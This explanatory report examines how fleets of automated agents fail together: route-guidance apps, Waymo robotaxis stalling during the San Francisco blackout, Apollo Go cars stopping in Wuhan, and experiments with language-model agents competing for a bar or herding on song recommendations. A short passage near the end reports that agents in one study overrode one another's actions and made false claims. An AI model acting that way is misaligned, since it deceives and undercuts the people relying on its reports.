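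*Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 90 news articles from 2010 to 2023 about problems linked to route guidance, including 50 from Britain and 29 from the United States. Of these, 59 described apps moving traffic onto residential routes or shortcuts, 34 reported congestion, 21 involved heavy goods vehicles and nine reported accidents. Local governments responded with street closures, turn bans and lower speed limits, which mostly worked, while residents' own measures usually failed. Because the researchers searched for news stories about the problem, these counts do not show how often guidance harms a neighbourhood or how many cars it sends there.

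### Empty robotaxis in an Atlanta cul-de-sac

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta's Buckhead neighbourhood, complained that empty Waymo cars kept driving in, turning around and leaving. One resident told WSB-TV that about 50 cars had come through between 6 and 7 one morning. Another time, a children's safety sign that a resident had put in the road blocked the cars from the cul-de-sac, and at one point eight of them were stuck trying to turn around.

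Nobody published an independent count of the cars. Residents' videos showed more than a dozen, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*. WSB-TV's crew, which arrived mid-morning, saw one Waymo with someone in the driver's seat.

Waymo said it had worked with its fleet partner to address the "routing behavior". It did not say what had caused the behaviour, what it had changed or how many cars were involved. The company also told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in busy areas so they can respond quickly to demand. A shared rule for positioning idle cars would explain why so many went to the same street, but the company has not confirmed this.

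One empty car turning around in a cul-de-sac bothers nobody, and a test drive with one car would probably have recorded a normal manoeuvre. The harm here was nuisance and residents' worry about children and pets. These cars kept moving, unlike the robotaxi fleets that have blocked streets during outages. A month later, residents of Westchester in Los Angeles complained that Waymos were parking on their streets at all hours (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026).

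### Guidance that spreads drivers out

Navigation services can also relieve congestion. In Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, Google's routing cut travel times by 6.5% and CO₂ emissions by 1.7% on average. In the Italian results, guidance also did better than no guidance in most cases, even when every vehicle used it.

A service could keep more of this benefit by giving different drivers different advice. In *Navigation services and urban sustainability*, Nanni and Pappalardo (2023) used simulations to show that adding randomness to suggested routes may help reduce emissions. In the example with two identical roads, an app that tossed a fair coin for each of the 2,000 drivers would usually put between 950 and 1,050 cars on each road, so trips would take 19.5 to 20.5 minutes. This method uses no live data, so outdated data can't skew the split.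 The service must still know roughly how much traffic each road can take and how drivers without the app behave.

Central planning is another option. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (2026) simulated an hour of very heavy traffic in which a planner rerouted up to half of the vehicles, and found that its method remained beneficial overall. The study compared routing methods under deliberately difficult conditions, so its figures do not predict the benefit on an ordinary day.

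Persuading drivers to accept the split is harder when the routes differ. With the ring road, the best plan gives 500 drivers a 15-minute trip and the other 1,500 a 20-minute trip. Nobody does worse than under purely selfish routing, but each driver on the ring road could save almost five minutes by ignoring the advice. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that today's services optimise each request separately because they cannot make drivers comply.

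A robotaxi company doesn't have this problem with its own cars, but its passengers can still choose a faster competitor. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) tested this in a simulation of 150 vehicles and two equal routes, where people could choose between driving themselves and joining an automated fleet. A fleet with randomised routing won a larger market share than one with the baseline method, which suggests that an operator can spread its cars out without losing customers.

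## Robotaxi fleets that stop together

When a robotaxi's software can't confidently choose how to proceed, the car sends a request to a human agent working remotely, whose advice the software can accept or reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. On three evenings between December 2025 and July 2026, dozens or hundreds of robotaxis in one city stopped.

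### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time driving in the affected area, according to the company's 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services (Waymo, 2026).

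Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, the car first asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer. Some signals failed as early as noon, but Waymo says its cars kept carrying passengers without notable problems during the first hours of the outage.

At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual. The agents took longer to answer, and some cars sat waiting at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

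Even so, most crossings went well. Waymo wrote in a 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, or roughly eight per car. Someone testing one car at one dark signal would probably have seen it stop, perhaps wait briefly for a confirmation, and drive on.

### 1,593 stops by 829 cars

California's regulator defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the area affected by the blackout. Several accounts have reported this count of stops as a count of cars. Local News Matters wrote that the blackout made over 1,500 of the vehicles inoperable, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a public hearing.

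This cannot be right, because only 829 cars were in the area, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. Some cars must have stopped more than once. The average was 1.9 stops per car, but some may have stopped many times and others never.

More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more, somebody had to retrieve the car, although some had already parked out of the way. Waymo also pointed out that some stops were unrelated to a dark signal, since the count can include a car that waited behind another vehicle in a jam.

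For these reasons, the figure of 1,593 may overstate how often cars stood waiting for help. But a two-minute stop counts the same as a fifty-minute one in that total, and the 96% figure doesn't measure how long the cars took to move again. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

### Delayed ambulances and fire engines

The city's own account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (February 2026), written also on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mention more than one driverless car. In seven cases, a stationary Waymo blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes.

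The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymos hindered its work:

- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get through.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
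- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. Dispatchers called the company at 5:43 pm, and ten minutes later they were still on hold.

Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46 pm, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article that Mass Transit (2026) republished. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

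Waymo's account and the city's differ in places. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews moved, but the city documented at least four and believes there were more. Waymo described the early afternoon as mostly free of trouble, but the car at the substation was in the way well before the surge. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo suspended the service.

SFMTA is cautious about drawing conclusions from its records, because city staff keep them to run emergency services and the blackout itself caused much of the disruption. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the large majority of those calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

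### How a queue can stop most of a fleet

A robotaxi fleet can cope well for hours and then largely stop. Suppose a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars shares 20 remote agents. Each agent needs two minutes per request, so together they can answer 600 requests an hour.

On a normal evening, each moving car sends 0.5 requests an hour, for a total of about 400, and the agents keep up easily. When the traffic lights fail, each moving car sends 2 requests an hour. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 1,600 requests an hour, and the queue would grow by 1,000 cars an hour.

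The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting sends no new requests. If M cars are moving, they send 2M requests an hour, and the system settles when this equals the number that the agents can answer:

2M = 600, so M = 300

The other 500 cars stand still. Since the agents answer 600 requests an hour, a car waits 500/600 of an hour, or 50 minutes. On average it then drives for 30 minutes before it needs help again.

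The change happens quickly. The number of moving cars rises by 600 an hour as agents answer requests and falls by 2M an hour as cars send new ones. If all 800 cars are moving when the lights fail, then after t hours

M = 300 + 500 e^(−2t)

After 15 minutes, about 200 cars have stopped. After an hour, about 430 have.

The next table keeps the 20 agents and the 2 requests an hour but changes the size of the fleet.

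| Cars in the fleet | Moving on average | Stopped on average | Time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% of the time | 6% of the time | 2 min |
| 100 | 94 | 6 | 2 min |
| 400 | 300 | 100 | 10 min |
| 800 | 300 | 500 | 50 min |
| 1,600 | 300 | 1,300 | 130 min |

A lone car pauses for two minutes every half hour, even during the blackout. But at about 320 cars, all 20 agents are busy all the time. Any car the company adds beyond that lengthens the queue without increasing the number of cars moving.

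The operator could keep 600 cars moving by doubling the number of agents, which would cut the wait to 10 minutes, or by halving the request rate, which would cut it to 20 minutes. The original 20 agents could just about keep up if each car made 0.75 requests an hour or fewer. To handle 2 requests an hour from each of the 800 cars, the company would need more than 50 agents, about 13 of whom would be busy on a normal evening.

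If the operator stops taking passengers after an hour, about 430 cars are still waiting, and the agents need another 43 minutes to answer them even if no car sends a new request on its way home. Such a backlog could be one reason San Francisco's reports peaked after 6 pm, though people may also have reported cars that had been standing for some time.

The example can't show how close Waymo's real fleet was to its limit, because the company has not published how many requests the cars sent that evening or how many agents were free to answer them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers Waymo and six other American companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their cars need remote help. Without that rate, a regulator can't calculate the fleet size at which a queue would form.

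### Cars that block one another

The example also ignores that a waiting car takes up a lane, and the car behind it may be another robotaxi. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout. Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the operator may have to free certain cars before others to clear such a jam, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

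Suppose car A is at the front of a line and car B is stuck behind it. If an agent answers B's request first, B still can't move. If 300 other requests are ahead of A's, both cars wait another half hour at the rate in the example. An agent who saw the whole street would answer A first.

Soon after the event, Smith offered several possible explanations. The outage might have cut the wireless link between the cars and the agents, or the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Or the company might have sorted and assigned requests poorly once there were too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Waymo later confirmed that there were too many requests, but its account does not show whether poor sorting made the delays worse.

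Smith also questioned how the industry classifies these cars. Engineers grade driving automation by levels, and a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. If a car pauses in a live lane until somebody answers, in a way a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. In the example, an operator who reacts after 15 minutes has 200 stopped cars to deal with instead of 430.

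Waymo's staff gave the hearing two reasons for the delay, according to The Voice of San Francisco. They did not cancel trips at once because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Waiting is reasonable if the lights are about to come back on, but the queue grows fastest at the beginning, so waiting on a wrong estimate lets a long queue build up.

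William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo in the Chronicle article. He thought the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them cross without human approval.

### Fewer requests for confirmation

Waymo has moved some way in that direction. It wrote in its December blog post that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it was starting out, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. A rule that suited a small fleet had stayed in place as the fleet grew.

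By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and could mark a region as blacked out so that cars there would send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director of product management, told the hearing in March that in a region-wide outage, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also said it had given its hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency.

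In the queue example, a message that cut the rate from 2 requests an hour back to 0.5 would remove the queue without adding agents. It would also remove a safety check from every car in the area at once. If the software misjudges a certain kind of dark intersection, many cars could then make the same mistake on the same evening, with no agent to catch it. The 7,000 crossings suggest that such mistakes are uncommon, but Waymo has not said how many of those crossings an agent approved first, or how often an agent told a car to wait.

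The humans who check the cars can also make mistakes. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Waymo's changes deal with dark traffic lights. Three months after the blackout, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan for a different reason. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began to hear of blocked roads at 8:57 pm.

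Much of what people know about the event comes from the press and from passengers.

| Statement | Where it comes from | Official status |
|---|---|---|
| Numerous cars stopped in the middle of roads | Wuhan police | Confirmed |
| A "system failure" stopped them | Wuhan police | Preliminary finding |
| Nobody was injured | Wuhan police | Confirmed |
| About 100 cars stopped | A traffic officer in a video, and press reports | No official count |
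| The cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers | Press reports | Unconfirmed |

The officer in the video spoke of at least 100 cars, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). A hundred days later, the technology news site 凤凰网科技 put the number at 80 to 100 in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). It also reported several rear-end collisions, which is consistent with the online videos mentioned in Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The car's emergency button and rear-seat telephone brought no effective help, and traffic police eventually rescued the passenger.

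According to the same article, the cars lost communication with the cloud, which triggered a rule known as the minimal risk strategy, and they stopped where they were. Customer service also blamed a network fault when speaking to a passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The passenger had reached customer service from inside the car within seconds, so at least some connections were working. This suggests that the fault was more likely in Baidu's servers than in the mobile network, although the telephone may have used a separate link. In April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. By early September, Apollo Go had not disclosed the specific cause.

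If the press account is correct, Wuhan's cars failed in a different way from San Francisco's. In San Francisco, a queue built up over an hour, and more staff or an earlier suspension would have shortened it. In Wuhan, one event affected all the cars at about the same time, and they all responded with the same rule. They were synchronised, like car chargers that all switch on when cheap electricity begins. Extra staff would not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars.

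Stopping when it loses its network connection makes sense for a single car. An engineer who disconnects one car and sees it stop would probably record the test as a success, and other drivers can steer around one stopped car. But a hundred cars that stop together on Wuhan's ring roads cause severe congestion.

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout the city the next day. In August, its cars reappeared in outlying districts. FintecDaily also notes a smaller, similar incident in July 2024, when several Apollo Go cars stopped in a Wuhan street and caused a jam.

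China has since adopted a national safety standard for automated driving. The industry ministry had published a draft for comment in February, before the Wuhan stoppage, so the standard was not a response to it. The draft that the ministry's experts completed on 16 June requires a car to respond reasonably using its own system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and bars it from leaving the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网科技. The authorities approved the standard on 30 July, according to 上游新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to cars with level 3 and level 4 systems, according to 唐 and 周 (2026), in *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*.

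If each car could drive on or pull over without outside help, it would not depend on a link the whole fleet shares, and the cars' failures would be much less correlated. Some correlation would remain, because a hundred cars that pull over at once need a hundred places to stop, and an elevated road may have none.

### The Presidio, 4 July 2026

On 4 July 2026, a large crowd watched fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge and then tried to leave the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end. The bridge was closed at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos got stuck in the traffic. Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them. One passenger described a long row of Waymos with no ordinary cars among them.

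Waymo attributed the trouble to extreme congestion and said "several" vehicles were involved. It has not published how many cars were there, how many had flat batteries or whether remote agents could reach them. Many people in the area had lost mobile phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that even with a connection, a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Together, these two problems would combine what happened in San Francisco in December with what reportedly happened in Wuhan, but nobody has confirmed that either problem occurred here.

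The effect of fleet size is harder to judge here. The jam held up human drivers too, and would have trapped a lone Waymo. But Waymo sends idle cars to places where it expects passengers, as it explained after its empty cars kept circling in an Atlanta cul-de-sac. A fireworks display is such a place, so many of its cars may arrive together. If they then sit in the same jam for hours, they may also run low on power together, just when tow trucks can hardly get through. Other incidents that evening did not depend on fleet size. One Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, and an empty one caught fire.

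### What a recall can repair

Waymo's November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes concerned a defect that a single car can have on its own, and the company has taken its cars off freeways for now in response. Rivers also describes a second recall on the same day, for cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand.

A manufacturer can find such a defect in any one of its cars and remove it from all of them. Inspecting one of the 829 cars from the blackout would not have revealed the shortage of remote agents. An inspector could have found the rule that makes a car wait for confirmation, but would have had no reason to object to it without knowing how many other cars were following it.

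Some defects may cause scattered incidents in normal conditions and correlated errors in unusual ones. In the December blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at intersections, according to Waymo. A car normally encounters an officer directing traffic only occasionally, so a fault in reading hand signals causes scattered incidents. During a blackout, many cars encounter officers in the same hour. The city's and Waymo's filings do not mention cars that ignored hand signals, but a larger outage could turn such a fault into a correlated error.

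### Emergency plans for a whole fleet

Experts had called for better plans before the blackout. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended scenario planning for emergencies, including plans that companies could activate at short notice. Smith and another legal scholar, Matt Wansley, had asked for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote agents and retrieval crews, streets blocked by driverless cars, and cities where many people depend on the cars.

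San Francisco also had an earlier warning. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message.

After the blackout, SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plans, test them in joint exercises, and update them whenever they add cars or expand their service area. The agency also wanted to know where stops happen and how long they last. Waymo had already argued in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in that proceeding, because its cars had coped in most situations and it had identified improvements.

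In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, and the department can limit a fleet's size when public safety requires it.

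The 30-second rule looks achievable even in a blackout. The 31 calls from San Francisco's dispatchers came at a rate of about six an hour and lasted five minutes each on average, including time on hold. Two or three people with no other duties could have answered them promptly, unless many other callers were using the line. Dedicating staff to these calls would be a cheap way to keep an ambulance from waiting behind hundreds of requests from cars.

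The two-minute rule is harder to satisfy in practice. A company can send the order in time, but a car that is waiting for a remote agent or is boxed in by other cars can't follow it. At 5:32 and 5:37 pm, the city sent messages telling companies to avoid the area near Grant Avenue, and a few minutes later a Waymo was blocking the street.

Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis in the road. An earthquake could cut power and communications at the same time, and it would send far more ambulances and fire engines into the same streets. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 cars in February 2026 to 4,488 in November, so a plan sized for the February fleet would have covered about 1,500 too few cars by November.

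## Language-model agents competing for a limited resource

Car chargers, radios and robotaxis follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. An agent built on a language model instead decides what to do after reading a description of its situation, so its designer can't look up how it will respond to a busy server or a crowded road. Researchers have begun to measure these responses by giving several such agents access to one limited resource, often in a version of the El Farol game.

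### Forecasts that defeat themselves

The economist W. Brian Arthur named the game in 1994 after a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. In the game, 100 people would like to go, but the evening is pleasant only if at most 60 turn up. Each person decides separately, knowing only how many came on earlier Thursdays. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because all 100 go if everyone expects 40 people, and nobody goes if everyone expects 80.

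People do better when their forecasts vary. For example, one person may expect the same attendance as last week, while another expects the average of the past month. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes early simulations in which people kept checking such rules against the results, and attendance fluctuated around the 60% level.

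*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the minority game as the bar problem with room for half the players. Each player picks one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Suppose 101 people play. If they all apply the same rule to the same history, they all pick the same side and nobody wins. If each tosses a fair coin, 46 or 47 win on average. If 50 follow a rule and the other 51 do the opposite, 50 win, which is the most possible, but someone has to arrange that split. Coin tossing works even for identical copies, as long as each copy tosses its own coin.

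### Three or four agents at the bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four language-model agents played the game with room for one or two. Each run lasted 30 to 100 rounds. Every agent knew the group's size and the capacity, and saw attendance in the last five to ten rounds. It then answered "go" or "stay" with a short reason. The agents couldn't talk to one another and didn't know that the others were language models.

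An agent scored +1 if it went and attendance stayed within capacity, or if it stayed home and attendance exceeded capacity. Otherwise it scored −1. Its instructions were to choose the winning action as often as possible.

The prompts also assigned each agent a personality: risk-averse, contrarian, trend-follower, optimist, pessimist, or neutral. The neutral personality added nothing to the prompt, while optimists, for example, were told that they expected the bar not to be too crowded. Some groups shared one personality and others mixed them. In some runs, software reversed each final decision with a probability of 15%, while in others the only randomness came from the model's text generation. The study covered 43 runs and 154 agent instances, where an instance is one agent in one run.

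For comparison, Mori and Johnson used agents that go at random with probability p = C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents. Average attendance then equals the capacity. With three agents and one place, p = 1/3, and overload means that two or three go:

P(nobody goes) = (2/3)³ = 8/27

P(exactly one goes) = 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27

P(overload) = 1 − 8/27 − 12/27 = 7/27, or 25.9%

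With four agents and two places, p = 1/2, and overload means that three or four go:

P(overload) = 4/16 + 1/16 = 5/16, or 31.25%

The language models did worse. With four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%.

With three agents and one place, the result depended heavily on the assigned personality. All the groups in this table used the larger models.

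| Group of three, one place | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Random, p = 1/3 (calculated) | 25.9% |
| Random, p = 1/2 (calculated) | 50% |
| All risk-averse | 25% |
| All contrarian | 70% |
| All trend-followers | 81% |
| All optimists | 89% |

The three contrarians follow the same rule, so they can cause the crowding they are trying to avoid. After a few crowded rounds, each may expect the others to stay home, so all three go.

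### Too eager or too alike?

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads largely to the agents reasoning alike. Agents that read the same short history see the same apparent pattern and move together, and by the variance formula this correlation makes overload more likely. But their data also fit the simpler explanation that the agents went too often. If three agents each went in 79% of rounds, independently of one another, they would overload a resource with room for one in 89% of rounds.

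The paper's measure of diversity also suggests that these copies shared a strong leaning towards the bar and did not swing back and forth together. The measure equals 3 when the choices of three agents are uncorrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The groups with a single personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98, and the coin-flipping control scored 2.80, so the language models' choices were no more correlated than coin tosses. This evidence is limited because the measure counts an agent that goes every time as uncorrelated with the rest.

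The scoring encouraged this tendency to go. When exactly two of the four agents go, the bar is full but not overcrowded, yet the two that stay home lose a point each. If the other three agents each go half the time, as in the random baseline, the fourth wins by going when at most one of them goes, which happens 50% of the time. It wins by staying home only when all three go, which happens 12.5% of the time. An agent trying to maximize its score should therefore go more often than the baseline does.

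If all four agents go to the bar with the same probability, that probability must be about 65% for none of them to gain by changing their own. The bar is then overloaded 57% of the time, so the smaller models' overload rate of 53.8% is roughly what well-informed selfish players would produce. Mori and Johnson make a related calculation for three agents and one place, where the payoff-maximising choice is to decide by a fair coin flip and the overload rate is 50%.

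The larger models' 72.5% is still too high to explain in this way. Four independent agents would produce it if each went 74% of the time, but at that rate an agent would win 41% of the time by staying home and only 17% by going. The models could have noticed this from the attendance record they had, but they did not correct their behavior.

### Weaknesses in the comparison of model sizes

Mori and Johnson's most striking result, that larger models do worse, is also their least secure. They acknowledge that the runs differed in group size, capacity, personalities and the use of random reversals, as well as in the model. They give no confidence intervals for the two rates. Some of the larger models are also newer than their smaller counterparts, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, so size is confounded with age.

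Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with overloads in 72.5% of rounds. A statistical procedure sorted the 154 instances into three types by their behaviour. It put 19 of the 20 instances from four-agent runs with larger models into a type whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. But every overload involves at least three of the four agents, so at a rate of 72.5%, the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54% of rounds. The two results probably come from different sets of runs.

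Groups of three or four are also very small, and the personality prompts alone moved overload from 25% to 89%. Developers have since released several newer generations of models. The experiment shows that agents with accurate information about the rules and the history can fill a resource less well than a random number generator, but it doesn't show how much worse a more capable model would be.

### Twenty agents that could talk

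Takata and colleagues placed 20 agents, all running GPT-4o, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and only those inside could tell. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, write a note to itself, and send a message to others within five squares who were in the same area, either inside or outside the bar. The prompt set no goal and didn't mention the number 12.

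In all ten runs, attendance rose to about 12 and then settled slightly above it. The agents inside chose to stay 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. One agent repeatedly left to make room for others, while the agents that had been there longest were the most likely to remain in a crowded bar. Cheerful messages with hashtags such as "#positivity" spread as departures fell.

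This bar was overloaded most of the time after it filled, by Mori and Johnson's measure, but the excess was small and attendance didn't swing between empty and full. Talking may have helped keep attendance steady, though the rules of movement probably explain much of the effect. Agents that walk one square at a time can't all arrive or leave at once, and those inside get new information at every step. In Mori and Johnson's game, everyone chose simultaneously and learned the result afterwards.

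The agents also brought shared habits from their training. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library" in the prompt, the 20 copies stopped gathering in groups before they went in.

Letting agents communicate doesn't solve the problem in general. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each agent served one user. The agents shared resources such as a calendar, a budget or a codebase. Without communication, the teams collapsed completely in two of the environments. Teams that could communicate still did worse than the coordinator in every environment, partly because they stalled as they grew, and their agents overrode one another's actions and made false claims. In the personal-assistant environment, the coordinator fulfilled a user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

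### How following others can go wrong

In many settings, agents treat one another's choices as evidence rather than competing for places. Suppose analysts decide in turn whether to recommend a stock that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each sees the earlier recommendations and has a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

If the first two analysts recommend buying, the probability that the stock is good is

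0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%

A third analyst with a bad signal still puts it at 70%, so she should also recommend buying. So should everyone after her, and their private signals no longer add anything to the public record. Economists call this an information cascade. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) uses these numbers to illustrate it.

The first two analysts are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, the third is in the same position as the first. In the long run, 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of such sequences settle permanently on the wrong answer. That is lower than a single analyst's 30% error rate, but a majority vote among 101 analysts who each reported their own signal would almost never be wrong.

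### Hits and flops among identical agents

*Music Lab*, a 2006 experiment, tested this kind of feedback on people. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download them. Some saw no information about other visitors. The rest were divided among eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular, and the hits differed from world to world.

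Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). In each of 13 runs, all agents used the same model but had different personas and musical tastes. The agents saw only the titles and lyrics of 48 new songs. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

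For every model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing what others had recommended. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw a running count of recommendations, with the titles in random order. In another eight worlds, they saw the counts with the most popular titles at the top.

The researchers used Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each world with the independent choices:

D = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

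Here p_i is song i's share of all recommendations in that world, and q_i is its share when agents chose independently. D is zero if the two sets of shares are the same.

All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent choices. The average divergence was about nine times that of the people in *Music Lab* when titles were in random order, and four times when popular titles came first. Independent groups of the same model agreed almost perfectly on which songs deserved recommendation, so the feedback caused their hits to differ. For every model in the worlds with sorted lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted the later results better than the songs' independent appeal did.

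Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were less susceptible. With sorted lists, the other models diverged 3.2 times as far as the reasoning models. GPT-5 came close to the human level, and three of the five reasoning models produced slightly more predictable results than people did. But the reasoning models still diverged clearly from their own independent choices. In the worlds with counts, popularity came up in every reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1.

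People also corrected early mistakes more reliably than the language models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had. Among the language models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero when popular titles came first. The models might have corrected their early mistakes in a longer run.

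The comparison with humans is rough because people in *Music Lab* listened to real bands, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and chose how many to try. People were also far more likely than the models to pick whatever was at the top of a list. The comparison between worlds is more reliable because it uses the same model and songs throughout.

### Traders that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found almost the opposite. They repeated a laboratory market from 2009 in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the price, all earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. The researchers replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

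In one version of the market, the price adjusts fully to every trade. It starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches 84.5 after two. A trader with a bad signal then values the asset at 70, so he should sell. Following the earlier buyers brings no profit because the price already reflects what they knew. In another version, the price reacts only weakly to trades. In a third, it stays at 50, so the same trader should ignore his bad signal and buy.

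The table shows how often traders bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one. Hansen and Lee call this behavior "rational", even though following the crowd would sometimes have paid better.

| How the price responds to trades | Finance professionals | Language models | Decisions in which following the crowd would have paid (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 46% | 61% | 0% |
| Weakly | 51% | 97% | 37% |
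| Not at all | – | Over 99% | 38% |

The 61% is an average across models that ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3. In most of the remaining decisions, a model followed one of the two signals and declined to trade on the other. When models ignored their signals and traded, they traded against the crowd.

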